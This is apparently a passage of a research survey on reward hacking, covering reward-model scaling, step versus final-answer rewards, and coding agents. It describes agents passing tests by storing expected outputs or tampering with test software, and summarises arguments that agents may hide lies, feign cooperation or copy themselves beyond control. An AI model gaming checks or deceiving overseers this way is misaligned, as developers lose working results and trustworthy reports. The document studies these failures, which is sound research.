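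In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models hacked less and benefited more from a better reward. But even the best combination, a 32-billion-parameter model with the better reward and clean data, had a hacking rate of 11.9%. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. A weak language model checked each answer against a list of criteria, and a panel of reference models checked its verdicts. All three policies reached similar scores from the weak checker, but the larger ones scored higher with the panel, so they served the designer better. They still exploited the weak checker about as much as the smallest policy did. Among the criteria that the checker newly credited during training, the share that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate for all three.

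Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, varied the size of the reward model as well as the size of the policy. Their policies, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, wrote pairs of stories and learned from which one a reward model, or judge, chose. One kind of judge gave only a verdict, and the other wrote out its reasoning first. Another, larger judge supplied the gold ratings. When a 4-billion-parameter policy learned from verdict-only judges, larger judges led to higher gold ratings, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With reasoning judges, the judge's size had a less consistent effect.

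The gold ratings come from a model that matched readers' votes on 79% of human-written story pairs. It may be less reliable on stories from policies optimized to score well with a judge. A limited check with another learned judge was inconclusive.

### How far a given amount of data can take a learner

If a policy can optimise a reward model too far, its developer needs to know where to stop. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit from the number of comparisons behind the reward:

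gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here the gain is the improvement in true reward over the starting policy, and σ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers. K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that suit a given question. The theory assumes that the answers' true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve.

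The formula describes a selection problem. The best of N random draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the question, and provide no information about any other answer. A policy can't reliably do better than choose the best of those 2pM answers, however well it optimises.

The possible gain therefore grows very slowly with more data. If 2pM is 1,000, the gain is at most about 3.7 standard deviations, and doubling this limit requires a 2pM of about a trillion. The formula also suggests letting K grow in step with log(pM). A smaller K leaves some information unused, while a larger one risks optimising the reward model's errors.

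To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score, compared with 57.1% for a line in M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form of the slow growth remains uncertain for this model. The researchers chose or reweighted answers from a fixed collection and left training policies to future work.

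By this account, a better optimiser helps only until it has extracted all the information in the comparisons. After that, the limit is the designer's information about the objective, which improving the agent does not increase.

### When no improvement on the proxy can do harm

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a designer can rule out harm altogether. They call a proxy and an objective hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the expected return on the proxy but lowers it on the objective. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable.

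Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose these rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the designer, while the proxy gives 1 for each. Any set of rooms that earns more than another on the proxy is then also worth more to the designer, because a single room is worth at most 2 and any two are worth at least 2.5. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, cleaning the attic and the bedroom still earns more on the proxy than cleaning only the kitchen, but it is worth only 2.5 to the designer.

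Even the first version fails if the robot can act at random. Always cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the designer. Cleaning only the kitchen on nine days out of ten earns 0.9 and is worth 1.8. The first policy therefore earns more proxy reward, even though the designer prefers the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, two rewards are unhackable over all policies, including random ones, only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The result also holds over only the nearly optimal policies, or only the nearly deterministic ones. Potential-based shaping is unhackable because it preserves the whole ranking. A proxy that omits anything important will generally be hackable.

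For a finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, by contrast, every objective has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the objective. This gives one way to understand the thresholds in the traffic simulation. A small network can represent only some policies, and a proxy may rank those correctly. A larger network adds policies to the set, which can create pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly but can't remove any that already exist.

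Skalse and colleagues stress that hackable rewards don't always cause hacking. If the kitchen is worth 3, a robot with time to clean all three rooms does so under either reward. Only a robot that has to choose between rooms can go wrong. Their definition also doesn't measure the size of the loss, so a proxy that misorders two almost equally good policies counts as hackable. The earlier bound of 2b / (1 − γ) is more informative for a proxy that stays within b of the objective at every step.

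### A fixed reward and an agent that knows its world

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that the loss will tend to be catastrophic when the agent is sufficiently capable. In their model, a designer has a true reward for every possible outcome and passes on some information about that reward, which determines the proxy. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards are consequentialist, meaning they depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

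Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two others. The first acts without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes, like a robot with an untrained network that simply falls over. It achieves nothing, but it also does little damage, and its value to the designer is V₀. The second knows its environment perfectly but maximises a reward unrelated to the designer's. Its value V̄ is typically far lower, because it changes the world in pursuit of a goal that nobody has. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between these two values.

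Their main theorem says how much the proxy must reveal about the true reward for the agent to reach the threshold:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) · D( V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2 )

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the unrelated reward. For each outcome, a capable agent has an average probability of succeeding in producing it across possible environments, and p is the highest of these averages. The function D(a ‖ b) equals a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)), with logarithms to base 2, and grows as b approaches zero.

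The factor 1/p arises because the designer fixes the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes the agent can reach. Suppose each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The agent picks the attainable outcome that the proxy ranks highest, which will typically be about a million entries down the ranking, so the designer has to make sure that most of the first million entries are safe.

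The theorem makes strong assumptions. Each outcome's true reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, so knowing that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. What the designer values is also independent of what the agent can attain. Marklund and colleagues relax the first assumption by dividing outcomes into known groups, with equal rewards within each group, and argue that the factor 1/p may remain just as large. But one group's reward still reveals nothing about another's. Real reward models learn patterns that carry over to new cases, as Gao and colleagues' reward models did when they improved answers that no one had labelled.

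The amount of information required also depends on quantities that are hard to measure. With V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.001 and p equal to one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits. A choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 million comparisons, about 13 times the largest number that Aouad and colleagues used. Collecting that many would be expensive but possible. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers, because describing one outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes and the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But finding a safe outcome can take far fewer bits than describing one in full. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, about ten bits are enough. The bound becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extremely rare or any particular outcome is extremely hard to attain.

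Aouad and colleagues use a similar model but find that too little information limits the gain without making a catastrophe likely. Their bound treats an answer that no comparison covers as average, and so as good as the starting policy. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the designer's starting point is much better than most outcomes a capable agent could bring about, so an agent that acts on a poor proxy leaves the designer worse off than before. That model is more plausible for an agent that runs a power grid than for one that writes stories.

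Marklund and colleagues propose limiting how much the agent optimises. They prove that for any positive amount of information, some proxy and some level of optimisation do better than V₀, provided that policies which look equally good to an uninformed designer sometimes differ in true value. Developers already limit optimisation by stopping training early or by penalising distance from the starting policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, such a penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Because limiting optimisation gives up some of what the agent could achieve, Marklund and colleagues suggest, as an alternative, that the agent keep learning the designer's preferences while it works, including by asking about outcomes it is unsure of.

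### Choosing among imperfect rewards

A designer who can choose only among proxies should still expect the best choice to change as the agent improves. Suppose two reward models follow the best-of-n formula, with α = 1 and β = 0.25 for model A, and α = 0.8 and β = 0.1 for model B.

| Distance from the starting policy, d | Improvement with A | Improvement with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
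| 2 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.60 |
| 10 | −15 | −2 |

A is better for light optimisation and B for heavier. At a distance of 10, optimising either one is worse for the designer than leaving the policy unchanged.

Raychev and colleagues observed such a reversal. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each of two reasoning judges of the same size, only one of which had been trained to judge stories. The policy with the trained judge reached a peak gold rating of 803, well above the other policy's peak. But by step 460 it had fallen to 501, while the policy with the untrained judge stood at 542. Which reward was better depended on how long the policy trained. More accurate judges didn't reliably produce better policies either. Reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on existing stories, but verdict-only judges produced policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight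 matched comparisons. The researchers had also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the written reasoning may not be the cause.

The convergence claim therefore holds only in part for imperfect rewards. The best available reward can change as the agent grows more capable, but it need not be the designer's objective or come any closer to it. A stronger agent may even do worse with every available reward than a weaker one did. If an agent maximises a proxy perfectly, the result depends only on how good the proxy's highest-ranked behaviour is for the designer, and not on the proxy's accuracy on ordinary behaviour, which designers can test most easily.

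The designer can also improve the set of rewards by collecting new judgements as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of dividing reinforcement learning into k equal stages with a fresh reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the formula becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With k stages, the policy could move k times as far from its starting point, and improve k times as much, before further optimisation did harm. Gao and colleagues expect this to fail beyond some number of stages, and each stage needs people who can still tell which of the policy's answers is better.

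## Reasoning models: rewarding each step or only the final answer

For some tasks, a designer does not need a learned reward, because a computer can check whether the answer to a maths problem matches the known answer, or whether a program passes its tests. Developers use such checks to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Rewarding only the final answer is like rewarding a chess program only for winning, and adding a reward for each sound step is like also rewarding the program for taking the queen. Early studies favoured judging the steps. In 2025, a model trained mainly on final answers equalled the leading reasoning model in mathematics, but researchers have since returned to more frequent rewards for longer tasks.

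### Learning from right and wrong answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the question and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. In reinforcement learning, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, so it arrives once, after the last token.

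In one common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model answers the same question several times. The method then compares the reward r of each answer with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The correct answers then have an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58.

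If all 16 answers are wrong, their rewards all equal the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts produces a correct answer in fewer than 2% of groups of 16. GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so when an answer is correct by luck, training reinforces the mistakes in it too.

A process reward instead gives credit for each step. It usually comes from a process reward model, a second language model that reads the problem and the steps so far, then scores the latest step. People can supply this model's training data by marking where solutions go wrong.

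### The early case for judging steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on school maths problems, using a language model with 70 billion parameters. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often annotators found a wrong step in a solution with the right answer. They trained a process reward model on 1,560 solutions in which annotators had marked the first major mistake, and an outcome reward model to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. In each test, the system generated 96 solutions to a problem and selected one by majority vote or with the help of a reward model.

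| Training | Method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on outcome scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
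| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on process scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Feedback on steps made little difference to final answers. It seemed to matter more for the steps themselves, since the model trained only on final answers more often reached the right answer by wrong reasoning. However, the annotators' judgements of the reasoning are noisy. The 19.8% in the first row would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough, so small differences in the last column mean little.

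The outcome reward model reduced wrong steps almost as much as the process reward model. Its scores agreed more closely with people's judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to their data. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same effect deliberately. A model writes out its thoughts, then predicts whether a solution's final answer is right, and is rewarded only for that prediction. The paper reports that the model also gets better at checking individual steps.

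In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder competition problems. They trained reward models on the same solutions with different labels, and found that labeling each step worked better than labeling only the result at every amount of data. According to *TextualVerifier* (2025), Lightman and colleagues' approach reached 78.2% accuracy on problems from the MATH test set. Some of the advantage may come from cleaner labels. Checking only the final answer gives credit to solutions that reach the right answer by accident, and labels made this way worked less well than outcome labels from a large process reward model.

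Lightman and colleagues used the scores to choose among finished answers, not to train the model that wrote them, so their results don't show how well the scores would work as a training reward.

Whether the convergence claim applies to step rewards depends on what the designer wants. A tutoring program has to show pupils correct reasoning, so correct steps are part of its designer's objective, however capable the program is. If only the answer matters, step rewards are a means of reaching it, and the convergence claim predicts that they will become unnecessary as the model grows more capable.

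### DeepSeek-R1's reward

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek presented two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, in *DeepSeek-R1*. The journal *Nature* published the work that September. According to the Science News article *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, maths and code suit the way these models were trained because their answers can be verified, unlike people's preferences about text.

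R1-Zero began as a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned to predict text. DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of imitating example solutions, on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model discovers. Its reward had two parts of equal weight:

reward = accuracy + format

For maths, the accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. For programming, it was based on running the code on test cases. The model earned the format reward by putting its reasoning between designated markers, separate from the answer.

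Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote over 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The solutions became much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" appeared five to seven times as often. The reward included nothing for length or self-checking, so the model presumably learned both because they led to more right answers.

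DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that language models exploit them during large-scale training. Retraining the reward models to counter this takes more computation and complicates the process. DeepSeek lists process rewards among its unsuccessful attempts. It found that individual steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check. Automatic labels may be unreliable, and people cannot label enough steps by hand. Like Lightman and colleagues, DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers.

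DeepSeek also tried a tree search like AlphaZero's, with a learned estimate of how good each partial answer is. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, and DeepSeek could not train an estimate good enough to keep improving the model. R1-Zero therefore succeeded on a rare reward without the kind of learned estimate that guided AlphaZero. This was likely because R1-Zero's earlier training on text had already enabled it to solve some competition problems, so many groups of 16 answers would have contained both right and wrong ones.

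R1, the version meant for users, was trained with more kinds of reward than R1-Zero. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent, left maths scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. For general questions, DeepSeek also used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward rose while the model's performance on programming contests fell. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1.

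The language reward is consistent with the convergence claim. It slightly lowered performance, so it did not compensate for a weakness at solving problems. DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable reasoning, which makes it part of the designer's objective, like KataGo's reward for a larger margin. A better reasoner would need it just as much. The helpfulness reward is a proxy for something DeepSeek could not check by rule, and better reasoning would not remove that difficulty.

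### Why adding up step scores rewards extra steps

Reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards. This causes trouble when every acceptable step earns a positive score, for example when a process reward model gives 0.9 to any step that looks sound and −0.5 to a clear mistake.

| Answer | Sum of scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 4 steps | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Correct, with 6 unnecessary steps added | 9.0 | 0.9 |
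| Wrong, 9 sound-looking steps and 1 mistake | 7.6 | −0.5 |
| One polite sentence and no solution | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When the rewards for each step are added up, a long wrong answer earns more than twice as much as a short correct one. A similar flaw let the simulated bicycle earn reward by riding in circles.

Potential-based shaping would remove this flaw by rewarding changes in the score, so steps that leave it unchanged would get no reward. But GRPO is a policy gradient method, and Gupta and colleagues proved that such shaping doesn't change the expected update of these methods. To make such a method learn more from the step scores, a designer has to give up the guarantee that rewarding steps won't change which answer is best.

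Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, use the lowest score instead of the sum. In their method, every step up to and including the worst one has the worst step's score as its return, and later steps have a return of zero. They implement this by changing each score rᵢ to

rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all steps of the answer, and then adding up the changed scores as usual. At their setting of T = 0.1, the mistake in the third row of the table gets more than 99.99% of the weight. The total is therefore almost exactly −0.5, however many sound-looking steps surround the mistake.

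When Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model to maximise the sum of its step scores, training collapsed by training step 25. In one of their examples, the model had written three steps of preliminary thinking and six steps of a solution with mistakes. The thinking steps scored well, so summing made them more likely and made the incorrect solution steps less likely. Models trained this way learned to think about a problem without solving it. When the minimum step score replaced the sum, training stayed stable for over 200 steps, and the model needed only about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy of one rewarded for final answers.

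Scoring a solution by its lowest step reward also encourages the model to write fewer steps, because another step can lower the minimum but never raise it. If each step has a 95% chance of a good score, a ten-step solution has only about a 60% chance of avoiding a bad one. At about training step 270, the model trained only on process rewards began to write replies such as "Thank you" or nothing at all. The process reward model gave these replies high scores because it scores each step without taking into account whether any others follow. The same thing happened in every run that used only process rewards.

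Cheng and colleagues prevented this by also rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems. But in a run that combined both kinds of reward and doubled the process rewards, the model began to write long, repetitive answers that the answer checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Whether step rewards help stronger models less

Few experiments compare step rewards across model sizes. Cheng and colleagues trained three models with step rewards, with final-answer rewards, and with both. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of maths problems.

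| Model | Before training | Final answers only | Process only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths model, 1.5 billion parameters | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| General model, 7 billion | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Maths model, 7 billion | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |

The advantage of using both rewards over final answers alone seems to grow with model size, from 2.7 points for the small maths model to 5.0 for the large one. But most of the large model's advantage comes from AMC23, a test of only 40 problems, on which it scored 82.5% with both rewards and 60% with final answers alone. Without that test, the advantage shrinks with size, from 3.4 points to 0.6, so these results are weak evidence of a trend in either direction. The comparison also uses each run's best saved model, so it leaves out the later collapse of process-only training.

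DeepSeek's results with models of different sizes are also mixed. It first tried training models with 7 and 16 billion parameters on final answers, but they did not improve meaningfully on AIME. Their answers grew longer but tended to be repetitive. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially, which suggests that weak models need more guidance than a final-answer reward provides. However, DeepSeek later used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter maths model that scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, well above GPT-4o's 9.3%. What a model has already learned about the subject seems to matter as well as its size.

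Smaller models gained more from imitating a stronger model's solutions than from reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter model that learned from R1's solutions did better on every test than one of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps. Uesato and colleagues count imitation of written solutions as process-based feedback, so by their definition such feedback helped the model that imitated R1 a lot. DeepSeek's largest model had no stronger model to imitate, so there is no comparison at that size.

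More skilled models may also need less outside judgement of their steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes language models that learned to judge steps themselves during reinforcement learning, as AlphaZero learned to judge positions. To test the convergence claim properly, researchers would have to train models of several sizes until they stopped improving, once with the best step reward they could find for each model and once with a reward for only the final answer, and compare the results.

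### Denser rewards for longer tasks

Longer tasks can make intermediate rewards necessary again even as models improve. Suppose an agent has to complete 50 turns correctly, where a turn is one action and the environment's response. If it gets each turn right 95% of the time, it succeeds in about 7.7% of attempts, and a group of 16 attempts contains a success about 72% of the time. At 80% per turn, only about one group in 4,400 contains a success. A better agent therefore learns more from final results on the same task, but successes become rare again if its developers give it longer tasks.

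One way to get denser rewards without labelled steps is to derive them from a model that has learned only from final results. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), Cui and colleagues call their version PRIME and keep updating the reward model as the policy changes. These implicit process rewards compare a trained model π with a reference model π₀:

reward for a step = β · log[ π(step | text so far) / π₀(step | text so far) ]

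β sets the scale of the reward. A step receives 0.69β if the trained model assigns it twice the probability that the reference model does. Because the probabilities of successive steps multiply, their logarithms add, so the step rewards sum to the reward that the same formula gives for the whole answer. Splitting one step into two therefore doesn't increase the total. Unnecessary text can still be rewarded if the trained model wrongly associates it with correct answers.

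*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trained such models on 33,000 maths problems with eight solutions each and used them to choose among answers. Adding labels for individual steps did not improve the results further. Cheng and colleagues note that methods like PRIME still depend heavily on checking final answers. In their comparison, a PRIME model averaged 48.9 on the same five maths tests, about the same as their own 7-billion-parameter maths model with final-answer rewards alone.

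*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the idea to agents and treats each turn as a step. It compares pairs of attempts at the same task and trains the reward model to give the better attempt a higher total. Each turn's reward is its share of that total. No person has to judge whether a particular turn was right, which is often unclear until the task is over.

Another option is to check steps by rule. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a system builds its solution from operations with declared input and output types. The computer checks every operation against its declared types, so there is no learned judge to exploit. But an operation can return the right type with the wrong content, such as a valid date that is not the one the user needs.

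When no single answer is correct, developers also use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. An answer that meets seven of ten equally weighted criteria might earn 0.7. This score gives more information than a pass or fail, but a language model usually has to decide whether the answer meets each criterion. Policies can exploit the model's mistakes, as they did with the weak checker of medical answers.

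With these methods, designers choose between a reliable but infrequent reward and a frequent one that a model can exploit. *VeriGate* (2026) describes process reward models as useful for speeding up learning but risky as the main reward. Cheng and colleagues' results similarly suggest using step scores to speed up learning and checking some final answers to keep the model solving the problem.

### Rewards from measured consequences

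In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), David Silver, one of AlphaZero's creators, and Richard Sutton make a broader case for rewarding results. They argue that future agents should learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable consequences in the world. An expert who scores actions before anyone has tried them can reward only those that already look good, so an agent that learns from these scores may never discover a better approach that the expert doesn't recognise. Silver and Sutton suggest signals such as heart rate and sleep duration for a health assistant, and exam results for a tutor.

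Silver and Sutton's proposal still involves reward design. A person would state a goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network would select and combine measurements into a reward. The person's feedback would then adjust the combination. This resembles the optimal reward problem, with the person's satisfaction as the designer's objective and the combination of measurements as the agent's reward. Silver and Sutton expect that people could often correct a poor combination gradually, after seeing its effects.

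In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes quotes from an earlier reply in which he argued that their approach leaves unsolved the alignment problem, the technical problem of getting an AI to pursue what its designers intend. He worries that the reward itself may be wrong, as when a coding agent earns reward for passing tests and replaces the tests. He also worries that an agent may not pursue the reward it was trained on. The agents he has in mind choose between plans using a learned estimate of value, which can be wrong about plans unlike any they have tried. People, for example, avoid addictive drugs that would trigger reward in their brains. The reward can correct the agent's estimate after it acts, but this is too late if the agent has already copied itself to computers outside its developers' control or changed its own reward.

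Byrnes also objects to rewards that depend only on what an agent visibly does and on the state of the world. Under such a reward, a penalty for lying amounts to a penalty for being caught lying. He expects a capable agent to learn to avoid being caught, and eventually to appear cooperative while it waits for a chance to act against its designers. Better measurements would catch more lies, but the agent would still gain from any lie that went undetected. He applies the argument mainly to a hypothetical future AI that learns much as the brain does, and to language models only if most of their ability comes from reinforcement learning.

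The argument is harder to apply to R1-Zero's maths problems, where an answer either matches the reference or doesn't, than to an assistant that works unsupervised for weeks. It is also a prediction from reasoning about how such agents learn, not an experimental result. But if a designer wants honesty and can measure only detected lies, every available reward is a proxy for honesty, and the convergence claim doesn't apply.

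Byrnes suggests studying rewards that depend partly on what happens inside the agent. He thinks human social instincts work this way, since people can feel pride or shame about things nobody else will ever know. He says he doesn't yet know how to build such a reward. He also considers ending the agent's learning before it fits the reward too closely, but expects that stopping after a set time would be too crude, because the agent would keep whatever mistaken goals it had at that point and would still have to apply them to situations it had never met.

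## Coding agents rewarded for passing tests

Developers usually judge a program by running tests, each of which gives the program an input and checks the output. Tests cover only some of the inputs the program will receive, so passing them is a proxy for working software, even though it can look like the designer's objective itself. Winning at chess is the objective itself, because the rules decide the result of every possible game. The convergence claim therefore does not imply that passing tests remains a good reward for a stronger agent.

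### How a faulty program earns full reward

A coding agent is a language model that can write files, run programs and read the results. During reinforcement learning, it receives a task description and submits a program, and a computer runs tests on the program. The reward may be 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, or it may be the share of tests passed.

Suppose the task is to find the median of a list of numbers. One test uses the list 3, 1, 2 and the other uses 9, 5, 7, so the right answers are 2 and 7. A program that sorts the list and returns the middle number passes both tests. A program that returns the last number also passes, because both lists end with their median. A program that stores the two expected answers and one that tampers with the testing software pass too, so all four earn the same reward.

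Training then reinforces all four equally. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and 2 others pass by an exploit, GRPO gives each of the six an advantage of about 1.29. Over many updates, the agent tends to shift toward the more reliable method. An exploit that always works earns 1 per attempt, while honest attempts that succeed a fraction s of the time earn s on average. The difference, 1 − s, is large on tasks the agent finds hard and zero on tasks it always solves, so the reward never favors honest attempts over the exploit.

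### Gaps between visible and held-out tests

An agent can also optimise against tests without training, by revising a program until the program passes them. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 long programming tasks, from a small parser with a reference solution of 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each agent received a written specification and visible tests, and improved its program over many steps. The researchers then ran tests that the agent had never seen.

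The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features. In the database task, for example, visible tests check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test may require both in one query. The specification already demands such combinations, and the reference solutions pass both sets of tests. Zhao and colleagues therefore use the difference between the two scores as their measure of reward hacking:

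gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| "Compiler" that stores expected outputs | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Genuine compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Compiler built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

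The second and third programs come from one run on a task to build a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a machine can execute. The agent first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines. Later it wrote a program that recognised the visible tests and returned stored answers. This program was useless for any other input, but the search procedure kept it because it scored higher than the compiler on the visible tests.

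The last program was a separate project, which its developers had checked against a standard collection of over 900 valid C programs. It handled valid programs well but often accepted invalid ones that a compiler should reject. The collection doesn't test for this, so the proxy gave the agent no incentive to get it right.

Longer tasks leave more room for such failures. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000. However, length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

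More searching did not reliably close the gap either. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers asked agents to speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors. The visible score measured the speed of each piece alone, and the hidden score measured the speed of training a whole model with it. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100.

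Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero. Nearly all models passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap was little more than the share of held-out tests a program failed. The trend therefore shows mainly that stronger models write better programs, and is only weak evidence about whether they are less inclined to exploit a test. When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. Most failures were like that of the database, whose parts worked separately but not together. A very weak agent can have a gap of zero, because a program that fails every test scores the same on both sets.

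Another weakness is how capability was measured. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school, university and professional subjects, which they call a coarse proxy for capability. It tests knowledge rather than the ability to design a large program, and leading models all score close to its maximum. The number of models was also small. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models ran in their own companies' coding tools while the others shared a third tool, so the tools may account for part of the trend. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models in the comparison, still had gaps of 43 to 48 points. When the models were grouped by their scores on SWE-Bench, a programming test, the weaker ones again produced fewer genuine solutions.

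### Hacking that appears in larger models

A training experiment suggests the opposite. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models with GRPO on about 3,200 programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test program with three known loopholes. A complete test program, not used in the reward, represented the designer's objective. They counted an answer as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the tests in the incomplete program but less than 10% of those in the complete one.

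The main model, with 14 billion parameters, at first improved on both the complete tests and the flawed ones. Its score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near training step 100, then fell to 0.12, while its score on the flawed tests rose to 0.86. By the end, about 65% of its answers were hacks. Because its complete-test score fell so far, the model must have stopped solving many problems of a kind it could solve earlier.

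In the same environment, the final hacking rate was 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for one with 7 billion and 65% for the one with 14 billion. Beigi and colleagues describe this pattern as threshold-like, but the figures fit a steady rise just as well, because the rate increases by about 18 points per doubling of size over the first interval and 17 over the second. Size may not explain the whole rise, because the 14-billion-parameter model had been trained to follow instructions, while the figures for the 7-billion-parameter model match those of a version without that training. Still, the smallest model had the same flawed reward and training budget, and it hardly exploited the flaw.

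The researchers also examined what the models learned before they began hacking. They gave each saved version of a model the same set of problems with proposed solutions, and asked whether each solution was correct, whether it would pass a limited test, and how a wrong solution could pass. Two other language models scored the answers. In the main run, scores on the three questions crossed a set level at steps 27, 47 and 103, respectively. Frequent hacking did not begin until step 164.

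These scores predicted later hacking even when few answers were hacks. Among versions with a hacking rate below 5%, those with the lowest combined scores had a rate of 5% twenty training steps later, compared with 37% for those with the highest. Hacking also appeared suddenly in the traffic simulation, but the designers had no comparable early sign. It is unknown whether the questions would also predict hacking through other kinds of exploit, since the environment had only three and the researchers chose them.

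### Skill, opportunity and willingness

The two results are compatible because a more capable agent is better at both the real task and the exploit. Suppose an agent tries to solve a task honestly and looks for an exploit only if it fails. Its hacking rate is then

(1 − s) · x · w

where s is the chance that it solves the task, x is the chance that it finds a working exploit, and w is the chance that it is willing to use one. The following numbers are invented to show how the rate can rise and then fall.

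| Agent | Solves the task | Finds an exploit | Hacking rate if always willing | If willing one time in ten |
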